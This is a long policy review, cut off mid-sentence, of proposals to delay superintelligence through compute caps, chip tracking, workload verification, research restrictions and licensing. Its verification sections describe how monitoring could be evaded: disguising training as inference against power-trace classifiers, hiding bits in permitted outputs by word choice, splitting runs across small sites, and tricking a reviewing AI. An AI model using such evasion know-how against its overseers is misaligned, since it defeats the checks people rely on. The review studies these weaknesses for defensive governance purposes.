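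Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, but say that gaining a year from it would be "quite optimistic". They mainly object that both rules cover only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Because methods improve quickly, a new model below that size may already be better than the larger, older models that the delay would allow. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models. They also fear that the limits will come too late, since their team members' median forecasts for an AI that surpasses human AI researchers fall in 2027, the earliest in May. Independent checks on companies' compute figures would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

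## Finding AI chips and checking their use

A company could evade almost any of these limits by using chips that nobody was monitoring. Inspectors therefore have to find the chips and then check how each one is being used. Both jobs are harder under an agreement between rival states, because a government that wanted to cheat could hide chips itself and order its companies to help.

### Counting new chips

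New chips are easier to find than old ones because a few factories make almost all of them. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuits with very short-wavelength light, and only ASML makes these machines. TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Most AI chips use versions of a single TSMC process, which Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can run. Two or three companies dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Nvidia has over 80% of the market for AI accelerators, according to MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026).

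China has its own, smaller supply chain for AI chips. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US-China agreement, names Huawei as a designer and SMIC as a manufacturer. American inspectors would need access to the Chinese plants, and Chinese inspectors to those that supply Nvidia.

Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring at the plants that make processors and memory. Inspectors would then follow the chips through packaging, testing and server assembly to installation in a declared data centre. Inspectors could tell AI chips from phone chips made in the same plant by the AI chips' large high-bandwidth memory and circuits for multiplying matrices. A plant that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

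The 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles is a precedent for such inspections. For thirteen years, inspectors could visit former missile plants, watch the gates, and weigh or sometimes x-ray vehicles big enough to carry a missile. AI chips are harder to police because they are small and their appearance reveals little about what they can do.

The treaty's technical body would keep a registry of AI chips. Each country would have 120 days to declare the location, type and number of chips in every cluster above the size limit, with serial numbers where possible. It would update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would stay on the list until inspectors certified its destruction, so that a country couldn't remove working chips from the list by reporting them as broken.

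### Finding chips already sold

Monitoring factories would not help with the millions of chips already in use. In its 2025 *Compute Forecast*, the AI Futures Project estimated the world's stock at about 10 million H100-equivalents and expected it to grow 2.25-fold a year. Cuofano's *The State of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that the major technology companies alone had 21.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 2.5 million in early 2024. If their stock also grew 2.25-fold in a year, it would reach about 48 million by the end of 2026.

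Scher and colleagues argue that old chips need monitoring as well as new ones, even if the old ones become a small share of the total, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored. They would start with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find and could exceed a training limit fastest.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for finding such clusters | Evidence most useful to foreign inspectors |
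|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Satellite images, power use, sales records |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections, monitoring of the black market |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Sales records, inspections, whistleblowers |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Sales records, owners' reports, whistleblowers |

One H100 uses about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home. A cluster of 100,000 needs 70 megawatts for the chips alone, and satellites can detect the substations, transmission lines and waste heat. A government might disguise a data centre as an aluminium smelter, which uses a similar amount of power, so inspectors might have to visit every smelter. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find clusters as small as about 10,000 chips. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult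 to find.

Smaller clusters are harder to spot by satellite, so investigators would rely more on documents and people. Governments would require owners to report their chips, then compare these reports with several years of sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors. They would probably inspect any buyer who appeared in the sales records but had reported nothing. Even secret government programmes have probably bought chips through channels that investigators can trace.

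A data centre also needs builders, cooling engineers and hardware suppliers, any of whom might mention an undeclared site in an interview or report it as a whistleblower. Governments could buy chips from owners who come forward, or offer them cheap electricity in a monitored facility. Police could pose as dealers to catch people trading chips illegally.

Chips could also prove roughly where they are by responding quickly to servers around the world, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a chip's reply arrives within four milliseconds of the server's request, the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. But each chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else. Owners of existing chips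 could also refuse to install the necessary update. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends checks that governments could introduce in about a year on where exported chips are, who uses them and what they are used for.

### Smuggled and Chinese-made chips

Smuggling breaks the paper trail investigators would follow. CNAS (2025) describes a smuggler who reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. Chinese sellers say they use foreign shell companies and relabel shipments as tea or toys. C4ADS (2026) traces current smuggling routes through university purchases and Southeast Asian ports.

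Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. That is 9% of Cuofano's count, but MUFG, citing Epoch AI, puts China's share of the world's AI computing power at 15%. The sources may be counting different things, but the gap suggests that a search for chips would start from uncertain figures.

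China's own production is harder to estimate. Court cases and press reports point to almost 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI describes as about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. That puts legal purchases and domestic production at about 1.2 million combined, so production alone was lower. Domestic production may be growing. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) finds that the American decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 doesn't appear to have weakened China's effort to make its own chips.

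### The 16-chip rule

Under the MIRI draft, any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Owners would still own their chips and could use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The largest data centres could stay where they are, but most clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips would have to move.

Scher and colleagues chose the number 16 to fit their limits on training compute. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers and might sustain half of that in practice, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10^16 useful operations per second. They would take

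10^22 / (1.6 × 10^16) = 625,000 seconds, or about a week

to reach the level at which a training run needs approval, and

10^24 / (1.6 × 10^16) = 62.5 million seconds, or about two years

to reach the level at which it becomes illegal. Someone with 16 hidden chips could therefore carry out a run that needed approval, but would need great patience to carry out a forbidden one.

The rule is fragile because, if algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, the limit would have to drop to a single chip after about two and a half years to stay equally strict.

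Second, eight sites with 16 chips each could together perform 10^24 operations in about three months if the links between them caused no delay. The draft therefore prohibits owners from networking small clusters or moving chips between sites to avoid monitoring. Under the draft, governments should make reasonable efforts to notice when someone is collecting chips, but they don't have to register every sale.

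The draft lets the technical body lower the limit if necessary, perhaps to eight chips, but Scher and colleagues expect even a limit of 16 to be hard to enforce.

### How much a covert project could hide

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, also known as AI 2040, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and then delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *Introducing Plan A*, its supplements estimate that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. A covert project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce an AI powerful enough to give its owner a decisive advantage.

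This target is hard to meet in China. If investigators found every chip that China had bought legally or made itself but missed one in twenty of the smuggled ones, they would miss about 33,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.6% of the total. The problem might be smaller by 2029, because AI chips typically last only a few years and inspectors could by then be counting new ones.

The hidden share also looks more dangerous under a strict cap. With 1.5% of China's current stock, a covert project would have about 30,000 H100-equivalents. At the rate used above, these could perform 10^24 operations in about nine hours and 10^26 in about 39 days, so the project could easily break MIRI's cap. The estimate of more than a decade depends on the project lacking the new methods and far greater compute needed to get from today's models to superintelligence.

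*Additional research for Plan A* reports that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that the team remains substantially uncertain. The 98.5% figure is a forecast for a search that nobody has tried. It also describes what investigators might find at the start, whereas a covert project would have to stay hidden from whistleblowers and intelligence services for years.

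### Telling training from inference

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know whether it is training a new model or running an existing one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) discusses two reasons why this is difficult. A government can prove that a run took place by revealing it, but it is harder to prove that there were no others. Inspectors who see enough to be sure may also learn commercial or military secrets.

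*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* credits Shavit's 2023 research on monitoring compute with the idea of checking the owner's records by re-running part of the declared work. Later researchers have added other methods, which differ in how much they reveal.

| Method | What inspectors need | What they learn | Secrets at risk | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
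| Physical inspection | Access to the site | How many chips there are and whether they are on | Site layout, and code if inspectors may read it | Available now |
| Power sensors | A sensor on the chip's power supply | Whether the current looks like training | Information about the type of work | Tested on real chips |
| Network limits | Control of the cables | That chips can't send enough data for efficient joint training | Very little | Possible with small changes to existing equipment |
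| Taps and re-running | Codes computed from the traffic, then samples to re-run | Whether the samples match the declared work | Only an agreed verdict, if isolation works | Designed, with some parts available |
| On-chip features | A secure processor or signed reports from the chip | What code or model the chip is running | Depends on who controls the chip's keys | Basic versions exist, stronger ones are at an early stage |

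Physical inspection already works in other industries. Two resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission work at each American commercial nuclear plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. An inspector in a data centre can confirm that chips are switched off or that nobody has removed them, but can't see what a running chip is doing.

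Inspectors who could also read the code, examine the records and question staff would learn much more. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that this combination could already make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. But such access would expose what companies and armed forces most want to protect. The MIRI draft allows lighter physical inspection and more automated checks at sensitive sites, which could make the treaty easier to accept but could also make it easier for a government to cheat there.

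### Reading a chip's power use

Training and inference leave different patterns in the electric current a chip draws, partly because only training updates the model's parameters. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) tested whether a sensor on the supply cable could distinguish these patterns.

Researchers recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 open language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on models that were not in its training data. The update step in training was especially easy to recognise.

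The researchers then tried four ways of making training look like inference and recorded another 680 traces. They trained a new detector on evasion attempts, leaving out the strategy being tested. It caught at least 99% of the training for three of the four strategies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* had predicted a worse result, that power use would probably be a poor guide when a government was trying to cheat. But a government could spend years looking for a fifth strategy, and one of the four already evaded detection better than the others.

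An error rate of 3% would also be too high for inspectors to act on a single trace. A chip produces 17,280 five-second traces in a day, so the first classifier would make about 500 mistakes per chip per day. Inspectors could combine many traces, since a training run that lasted weeks would give them thousands of chances to notice it. Combining traces would help less if the classifier misclassified the same kind of permitted work every time.

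*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) takes this approach to a newer Nvidia chip, the H200, and compares the current the chip draws with the work its owner declared. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the patterns of training and inference may become harder to tell apart as the two grow more alike. Reinforcement learning already mixes training and inference.

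### Limiting the network

Inspectors could make large-scale training impractical by replacing the fast cables between groups of chips with slow ones. Many chips training one model must constantly exchange updates to its parameters, which requires fast connections. The chips could still serve users, because most of the data entering and leaving the building for that purpose is text, which slow cables carry easily.

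Suppose each group could send 10 megabytes per second. Serving 1,000 users at 50 tokens per second each, with about four bytes per token, would require only 0.2 megabytes per second. But sending one update for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte per parameter, would take about 28 hours, and a normal training run makes many thousands of updates.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers this approach especially promising because inspectors wouldn't need to see any code. In its example, groups of 128 chips have fast connections to one another but very slow ones to the outside, which would prevent thousands of chips from working together efficiently. But one group of 128 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in about three months, so MIRI's cap would require smaller groups or additional checks. The slow outside connections would also hinder services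 that send a lot of data, such as video generation.

### Re-running a sample of the work

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a system in which inspectors can check any piece of work but normally see none of it:

1. A device called a network tap copies all traffic entering or leaving a group of chips. It computes a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspectors receive the hash, and the owner keeps the data.
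2. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random.
3. The owner loads the matching data into an isolated set of computers inside the data centre. If the data is missing or doesn't produce the same hash, the owner has failed the check.
4. At least three computer systems re-run the work separately and compare results. The owner trusts one of them, the inspectors trust another and a third party trusts the last.
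5. Only an agreed result leaves the room, such as confirmation that the sample was normal inference on an approved model.

Neither side has to trust the other's chips. A simple glass splitter copies the signal leaving each device so that both sides can see all of it, and both can check the splitter under a microscope.

Random sampling reduces the number of records inspectors have to check. If one record in 10,000 were false, inspectors who checked 30,000 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false one. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of pieces of work a day, and argues that a government cheating in secret would have to avoid detection every time. But a failed check might also come from a faulty chip or a software error, so the two sides would need to agree on a procedure for finding the cause.

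The system can check only the traffic it records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which describes a tap of this kind, notes that a tap at the edge of a data centre doesn't directly stop hidden work inside, but makes it harder to get the results out. A cheater could still try to hide information in permitted answers, for example by choosing between two equally suitable words to represent a 0 or a 1.

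*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets three targets for dealing with such tricks, any one of which could give confidence that checks on inference would substantially slow training:

- The owner proves what the chips were doing for more than 95% of their computation.
- Inspectors wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, so hidden training can't build on earlier results.
- Re-running the outputs limits hidden messages to less than 0.01% of the channel's capacity.

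Its author knew of no prototype that met any of them. Cankaya estimates that wiping the working memory of a group of chips would take tens of minutes and wiping its storage drives would take hours, which is too slow for the second target.

### Features built into chips

A chip could check its own use and send inspectors a signed report. Some chips already offer a basic form of this called confidential computing. *AViD Workshop 2026* explains that confidential computing can prove that the chip has loaded the expected model and that nobody has altered the code. But the proof is only as trustworthy as the company that made the chip and manages its keys. Current versions offer little protection against physical attacks on the chip, and they are generally not practical for training or running the largest models.

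A more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), adds a secure processor that can save copies of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. An enclosure destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still describes the design as at an early stage in 2026.

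Scher and colleagues hope that such features will eventually replace most inspections. They expect secure versions to take two to five years to develop, plus more time to fit them to existing chips or manufacture new ones. Cankaya thinks researchers should give much less priority to building a chip that rival states would both trust. Nuclear arms control researchers have pursued a similar goal for three decades and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. A manufacturer can also sabotage a chip in ways that even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal. This is a strong objection for a treaty between the United States and China, since one side would probably have designed the chips, but it matters less for a government checking its own companies.

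### Training spread over many sites

Developers normally train a large model in one place because the chips exchange so much data. They can reduce the data sent between sites by letting each site train its own copy of the model for a while, then combining the changes. Clark (2025) describes a method from Google DeepMind that needs about 100 times less bandwidth. In the example above, that would cut the time for each update from 28 hours to about 17 minutes.

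These methods work at scales well below the frontier. Developers used one of them to train Covenant-72B, an open model with 72 billion parameters, on about 20 separate groups of chips. The model was about as capable as a good open model from 2023. A frontier run might involve thousands of groups, and there is little public evidence about how well the methods work at that scale.

Even so, inspectors have to allow for a forbidden run split across several smaller sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that sites with about 5,000 chips each could contribute to the same large run, so it recommends tracking chips and their supply chain instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Under the MIRI draft, governments would also restrict research into training methods that could work outside monitored facilities.

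### Checking what inference is used for

Most of these methods aim to show that chips are not training a new model. Scher and colleagues thought this would be enough in August 2025, when existing models didn't seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That assumption is weaker now because companies use AI agents for a growing share of their research. A data centre that only ran existing models could still help design better ones.

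Checking the purpose of inference is much more intrusive. Under Cankaya's proposal, AI systems in the isolated room would check samples of the outputs for forbidden uses. The samples could include private conversations and trade secrets, so even a small leak would matter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that nobody has yet produced a comprehensive scheme for governing inference.

### How soon the checks could start

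*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that most of the methods it reviews need years of research, but *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the monitoring technology in the AI Futures Project's plan would be ready in one to two years. Cankaya aims for a system that governments could install in weeks or months using existing types of components, for less than 10% and ideally less than 1% of the cost of the monitored hardware. Several parts of it still need testing against determined attackers. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* says the company is building verification tools but needs companies and governments to decide which claims matter most.

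AI Frontiers' claim that a slowdown could begin now is compatible with these estimates if governments accept more intrusive inspections. Inspectors can read code today, but they can't yet reliably check a rival's data centre without learning its secrets. One suggestion in the comments on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, the LessWrong version of Cankaya's paper, is to check inference first and audit new models after training until methods for checking training are ready. That would suit a managed slowdown better than a ban, because an audit after training can't prevent a dangerous model from being created.

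The MIRI draft's rules would apply even before better technology is available. If inspectors can't establish that a group of chips is being used within the rules, the owner must switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off.

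## Restrictions on AI research

Even if inspectors found every large cluster of chips, they would still miss many small ones, and better training methods make small clusters more capable every year. Advocates of a long halt therefore want to restrict research as well as hardware. Scher and colleagues admit this is "normally a bad idea", but think limits on chips alone would only delay superintelligence until someone could build it on unmonitored computers.

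### Why better methods threaten a halt

Scher and colleagues see three dangers in continued research. One is steady algorithmic improvement, the threefold yearly gain that weakens a compute cap. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models released between 2023 and 2025 to estimate a yearly gain of 16- to 60-fold for developers catching up with a capability that others have already reached.

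Progress can also jump, as it did when the transformer cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2. Governments could see their limits failing if progress were steady, but a jump might come with little warning. Finally, researchers might develop a different kind of AI that needs far less compute, perhaps by imitating the brain. People learn from much less data than language models do, which suggests that more efficient methods exist.

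Barnett estimates that the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. Sixteen H100s, the most that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, could repeat them in under two hours. About half of the 36 methods in Barnett's study could have been developed with eight H100s. These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests on larger models. If requirements kept growing at the past rate, a typical new method in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s. But researchers who were short of chips would probably learn to use them more efficiently.

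A new method may also be worth less to someone with few chips. In the experiments reported in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, an older kind of network needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. A small secret laboratory might therefore gain little from a discovery, or not realise how important it was. This is a good reason to expect chip limits to slow research somewhat, but the evidence comes from language models and may not apply to other kinds of AI.

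### What the MIRI draft would forbid

The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its capabilities or greatly reduce the compute it needs
- methods for training outside monitored facilities or evading the compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- faster or more efficient designs for AI chips

The treaty's technical body would classify restricted research as either prohibited or controlled, and governments would monitor the controlled research. They would also have to stop people from funding, teaching, publishing or hosting prohibited research. A company couldn't avoid the ban by hiring someone in a second country to run experiments on chips in a third.

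Research for a specific purpose would remain unrestricted as long as it didn't advance general capabilities. The draft's examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks.

The list of approved techniques for training runs above 10^22 FLOP would cover network designs, training algorithms and ways of choosing or generating data. Inspectors would have to check whether a technique was on the list, which is easier than predicting what it might lead to. An unfamiliar technique would also be evidence that someone had done forbidden research. Nobody would routinely check smaller runs, so governments would have to rely on watching people.

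### Whom governments would watch

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, examines how governments could check compliance with such rules, leaving open exactly which research to ban. The paper considers three kinds of violator:

- a secret state project, possibly with a hidden data centre
- a known company, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, that generally obeys the law but has the skill to make rapid progress
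- academics or small groups acting out of conviction, who would probably progress slowly unless they found a new approach

Organisations and people whose lawful work was close to prohibited research would have to declare themselves and accept monitoring. Scher thinks that probably thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to contribute to frontier AI. The MIRI draft estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical. But millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, so monitoring researchers would work only while frontier research required rare skills.

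Scher expects the law itself to deter most researchers and investors, and so informally guesses that making the research a crime would cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Scher calls this figure speculative.

### How well the checks might work

Scher lists 28 measures and ranks them by informally weighing their benefits and drawbacks, but doesn't estimate how often any of them would succeed. The table covers the main measures.

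| Measure | Scher's assessment |
|---|---|
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | One of the best ways to find secret projects, and easy to start |
| Intelligence gathering | Also one of the best, but AI research leaves fewer physical traces than a weapons programme |
| Interviews with researchers and officials | Easy to start, with a precedent in chemical weapons inspections |
| Search warrants | Useful because researchers keep notes, but need international oversight |
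| Lie detectors | Unproven, and useful only as a reason to investigate further |
| Signed statements from several employees | Cheap, but ineffective against a highly competent cheat |
| AI review of a company's code | One of the best checks on declared companies, if nobody can trick or bypass the reviewing AI |
| Tests for unexplained gains in capability | Can prompt an investigation but can't prove a violation |
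| Review of training code for new methods | Especially valuable on monitored chips, but no help with hidden ones |
| Monitoring what people ask AI models to do | Reliable only if it covers nearly all the relevant chips |

Scher suggests rewarding whistleblowers as one American financial regulator does. It pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to informants and their families. Interviews with researchers could reveal less, because the researchers' own government might supervise the interviews. Supervision would protect researchers from mistreatment by foreign officials, but it could also discourage honest answers about a secret state project.

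Governments could limit the compute available for experiments. Barnett describes an allowance of, for example, 10^21 FLOP a month for each researcher or company. A total limit close to that amount would still have permitted about half of the methods in the study, so the allowance would have to be much smaller to stop most research of that kind. Software could also monitor a chip's power use and other activity for signs of forbidden experiments, but Scher thinks most realistic definitions of forbidden research would be hard to enforce this way. A small experiment on a banned method may look the same as one on a permitted method.

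Scher considers hidden data centres the hardest problem and knows of no way to reliably find every cluster of eight H100s. Reviewing code on monitored chips would still help, because a secret group that found a better method would probably want a large cluster to make full use of it.

### When AI systems do the research

Many of these checks depend on people noticing or reporting a violation. Suppose each member of a secret project has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. With 500 members, the chance that nobody does is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. With ten members, it is about 90%.

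AI agents could let ten people do the work of hundreds. Scher points out that a covert project needs both experts and chips today, but would need only chips once AI could do the research by itself. Companies are already moving in that direction. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that AI leads 26% of the company's AI research and development.

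Automating research would make declared companies easier to monitor, since recording everything an AI agent does raises fewer legal and moral objections than recording everything a scientist does. But this monitoring would miss agents running on hidden chips. Scher therefore suggests preventing the development of models that can do AI research. For example, governments could limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require the model to score poorly on tests of AI research. However, nobody can yet establish the upper limit of a model's abilities, and these limits would not affect capable models that already existed.

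A planned American bill takes a similar approach. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that Representative Ro Khanna wants to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties for violations.

### Ordinary research and safety research

General research is hard to separate from specific research. A method for training a medical model on half the data might also improve the training of every other model. Scher proposes that researchers register their plans in advance, but concedes that predicting the effects of research is inherently difficult. Scher and colleagues hope the restrictions will do negligible damage outside AI, but accept that they may have to be "somewhat broad within AI".

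Safety research raises the same difficulty. *ai 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's scenario, gives the example of a new network design that is easier to interpret but also learns from less data. Banning it would leave models harder to understand, while allowing it would weaken a compute cap. This is a serious problem for the MIRI draft, because its halt is mainly meant to give alignment researchers time. If some of them need new training methods, their progress will depend on how readily the technical body allows controlled research.

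Even a ban aimed only at superintelligence has to define superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits Sanders's bill would ban.

### Freedom of speech

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how American courts might treat these restrictions. The First Amendment's free speech protections don't cover AI hardware. They probably cover training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not model weights, which are instructions to a machine. In 1996 a court agreed with Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as an academic project, that software could be speech. The Supreme Court has never settled whether it is.

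A law that classified AI research as secret would probably lead to prior restraints, meaning bans on speech before publication, which courts presume unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. It failed to do so in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 it persuaded a court to block a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

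Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for restricting publication because of a speculative danger, even an existential one. The attack on Hugging Face gives the government better evidence of danger than it had in 2025, but the damage was far from irreparable. Limits on chips and large experiments would therefore be easier to defend in an American court than a ban on publishing ideas.

### Surveillance and published knowledge

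Some of Scher's proposals would be very intrusive. They include monitoring software on researchers' work computers, secure offices where personal phones are forbidden, and undercover operations to catch people willing to join a secret project. Scher warns that officials could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Whistleblower programmes carry much less of this risk. Automated reviews could limit intrusion if they showed human inspectors only suspected violations.

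Monitoring cannot make methods secret again once they are public. The papers on Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 describe in detail how those models were trained, and Scher thinks open-source knowledge may be only several months behind the frontier. Research limits could slow the growth of this knowledge, but only chip limits could stop someone from using known methods at a larger scale.

### Nuclear secrecy and Asilomar

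Nuclear physicists began keeping secrets before governments required it. In 1940 Leo Szilard and others withheld several papers, including one that showed graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists rejected graphite because of a faulty measurement and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it for key experiments. Withholding the graphite paper may have mattered a great deal, but it worked partly because of the German error, and the basic science of the atomic bomb was already public.

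In 1946 the United States made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone created it, even outside government. The weapons still spread, and nine states now have them, but there are no widely publicised reports of a private group having one. This is probably in large part because building one requires uranium or plutonium and large industrial plants. Chips are a similar constraint on AI, but research into better training methods can reduce the number of chips a developer needs, whereas no research can remove a nuclear bomb's need for nuclear material.

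Encryption may be a closer comparison. The United States classed it as a munition until 1996, but it ran on ordinary computers and spread anyway.

Biologists had more success with voluntary limits. In 1974, they paused some work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and the pause held until the 1975 Asilomar conference in California. There they agreed on guidelines that prohibited some especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning genes for toxins. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its funding in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as the risks came to seem smaller.

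Asilomar shows that scientists can agree to stop particular experiments for a short time. A halt on AI research would be broader and might last decades, and companies would lose far more money by complying. Paying researchers to do other work could help. The International Science and Technology Center has done this since 1994 for nuclear scientists from the former Soviet Union.

### Making all research public

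The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that companies keep developing AI, but slowly, and that nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments become public immediately. Model weights and some data would stay secret. Anyone could buy computing time in the data centres these companies use and run experiments on the latest models.

To protect the weights, the data centres would release only about one megabyte per second, all of it copied to a public database. Even a thief who controlled the whole connection would need about 12 days to extract a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each.

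The transparency plan compares this with more secretive arrangements:

| Arrangement | Share of new algorithms expected to leak |
|---|---|
| Nearly all research is public | 67% |
| Researchers work inside a secure site but can leave, and auditors publish edited reports | 47% |
| Researchers can't leave the site or send information out | 14% |

These are very rough guesses by people who say they are not security experts. A fourth option, close to MIRI's, would ban AI research that needs a lot of compute, leaving few new algorithms to leak.

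The AI Futures Project prefers openness because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects. If all research were public, outside experts could check companies' safety claims, and companies would have less reason to race for better algorithms because rivals would see them immediately. The plan would also slow the development of new methods, partly to limit how much could leak.

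Governments would still ban some research. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes Krier's objection that "a cadre of elites" would decide which research was permissible. It replies that American and Chinese regulators would ban only egregiously dangerous lines of research, and that anyone could examine the evidence for their decisions.

Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, by a METR employee, describes how hard it is to assess AI companies without full transparency. METR had to justify its questions in advance and let the companies redact their answers. But the essay also says full transparency would be very hard to achieve, because companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States much of its lead over China. Transparency could also discourage companies from doing safety research that might embarrass them.

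Whether to publish new methods or keep them secret depends heavily on how much they would help someone with few chips. If most methods help only in large data centres that inspectors can monitor, publishing them adds little danger and improves oversight. But nobody could undo the publication of a method that made small, hidden clusters dangerous.

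## Licensing, audits and current law

A limit on training or research works only if someone can refuse permission or stop work that has begun. Governments use licences to do this for reactors and aircraft. As of December 2026, no law in the European Union or the United States requires a licence to train an AI model.

### How a licence to train would work

Proposals differ in detail, but a full licensing scheme for large training runs would have five parts:

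1. **Application.** Before the run, the developer tells the regulator how much compute it will use and how capable it expects the model to be.
2. **Evidence.** The developer shows how it will protect the weights from theft and isolate the model during training, and what tests of its earlier models suggest about the new one.
3. **Conditions.** The regulator refuses the licence or attaches terms, such as no internet access during training or a ceiling on measured capability.
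4. **Inspection.** Inspectors or approved assessors read the training records and test partly trained versions.
5. **Power to stop.** The regulator can order a pause, and the developer must be able to obey quickly.

Inspections are hard to fit into a training run. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would perform 2 × 10^26 operations in about 58 days. If assessors needed two weeks to test a partly trained model, the developer would complete another quarter of the run before receiving their results. A licence would therefore have to specify whether training stops during the tests. Stopping is safer, but the developer would have to find other work for its chips or leave them idle.

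### From licensing releases to licensing training

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, is the best-known early version of the idea. It proposed that governments set safety standards and require developers to register and report on their most capable models. Governments could enforce the standards through licensing, perhaps of development as well as release, or by giving a supervisory authority the power to punish violations.

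Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a narrower plan in June 2026. Qualified third parties would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse the model's release. Developers would need a licence to release such a model, but could train any model without one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face a month later came from unreleased models, so a check before release would have come too late.

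By November, Amodei went further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", but it sets out five principles for legislation that would cover training. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay, companies would have to assess risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally. The government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as releases. Companies also could not train or deploy models above set capability levels without matching gains in safety and security.

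Under the limit on estimated risk that Lifland and colleagues would ideally use, a company could earn permission to continue by switching to an algorithm that was safer but ten times less efficient. Their example of a rule is that a company must keep existential risk below 1% a month. A steady risk of 1% a month adds up to

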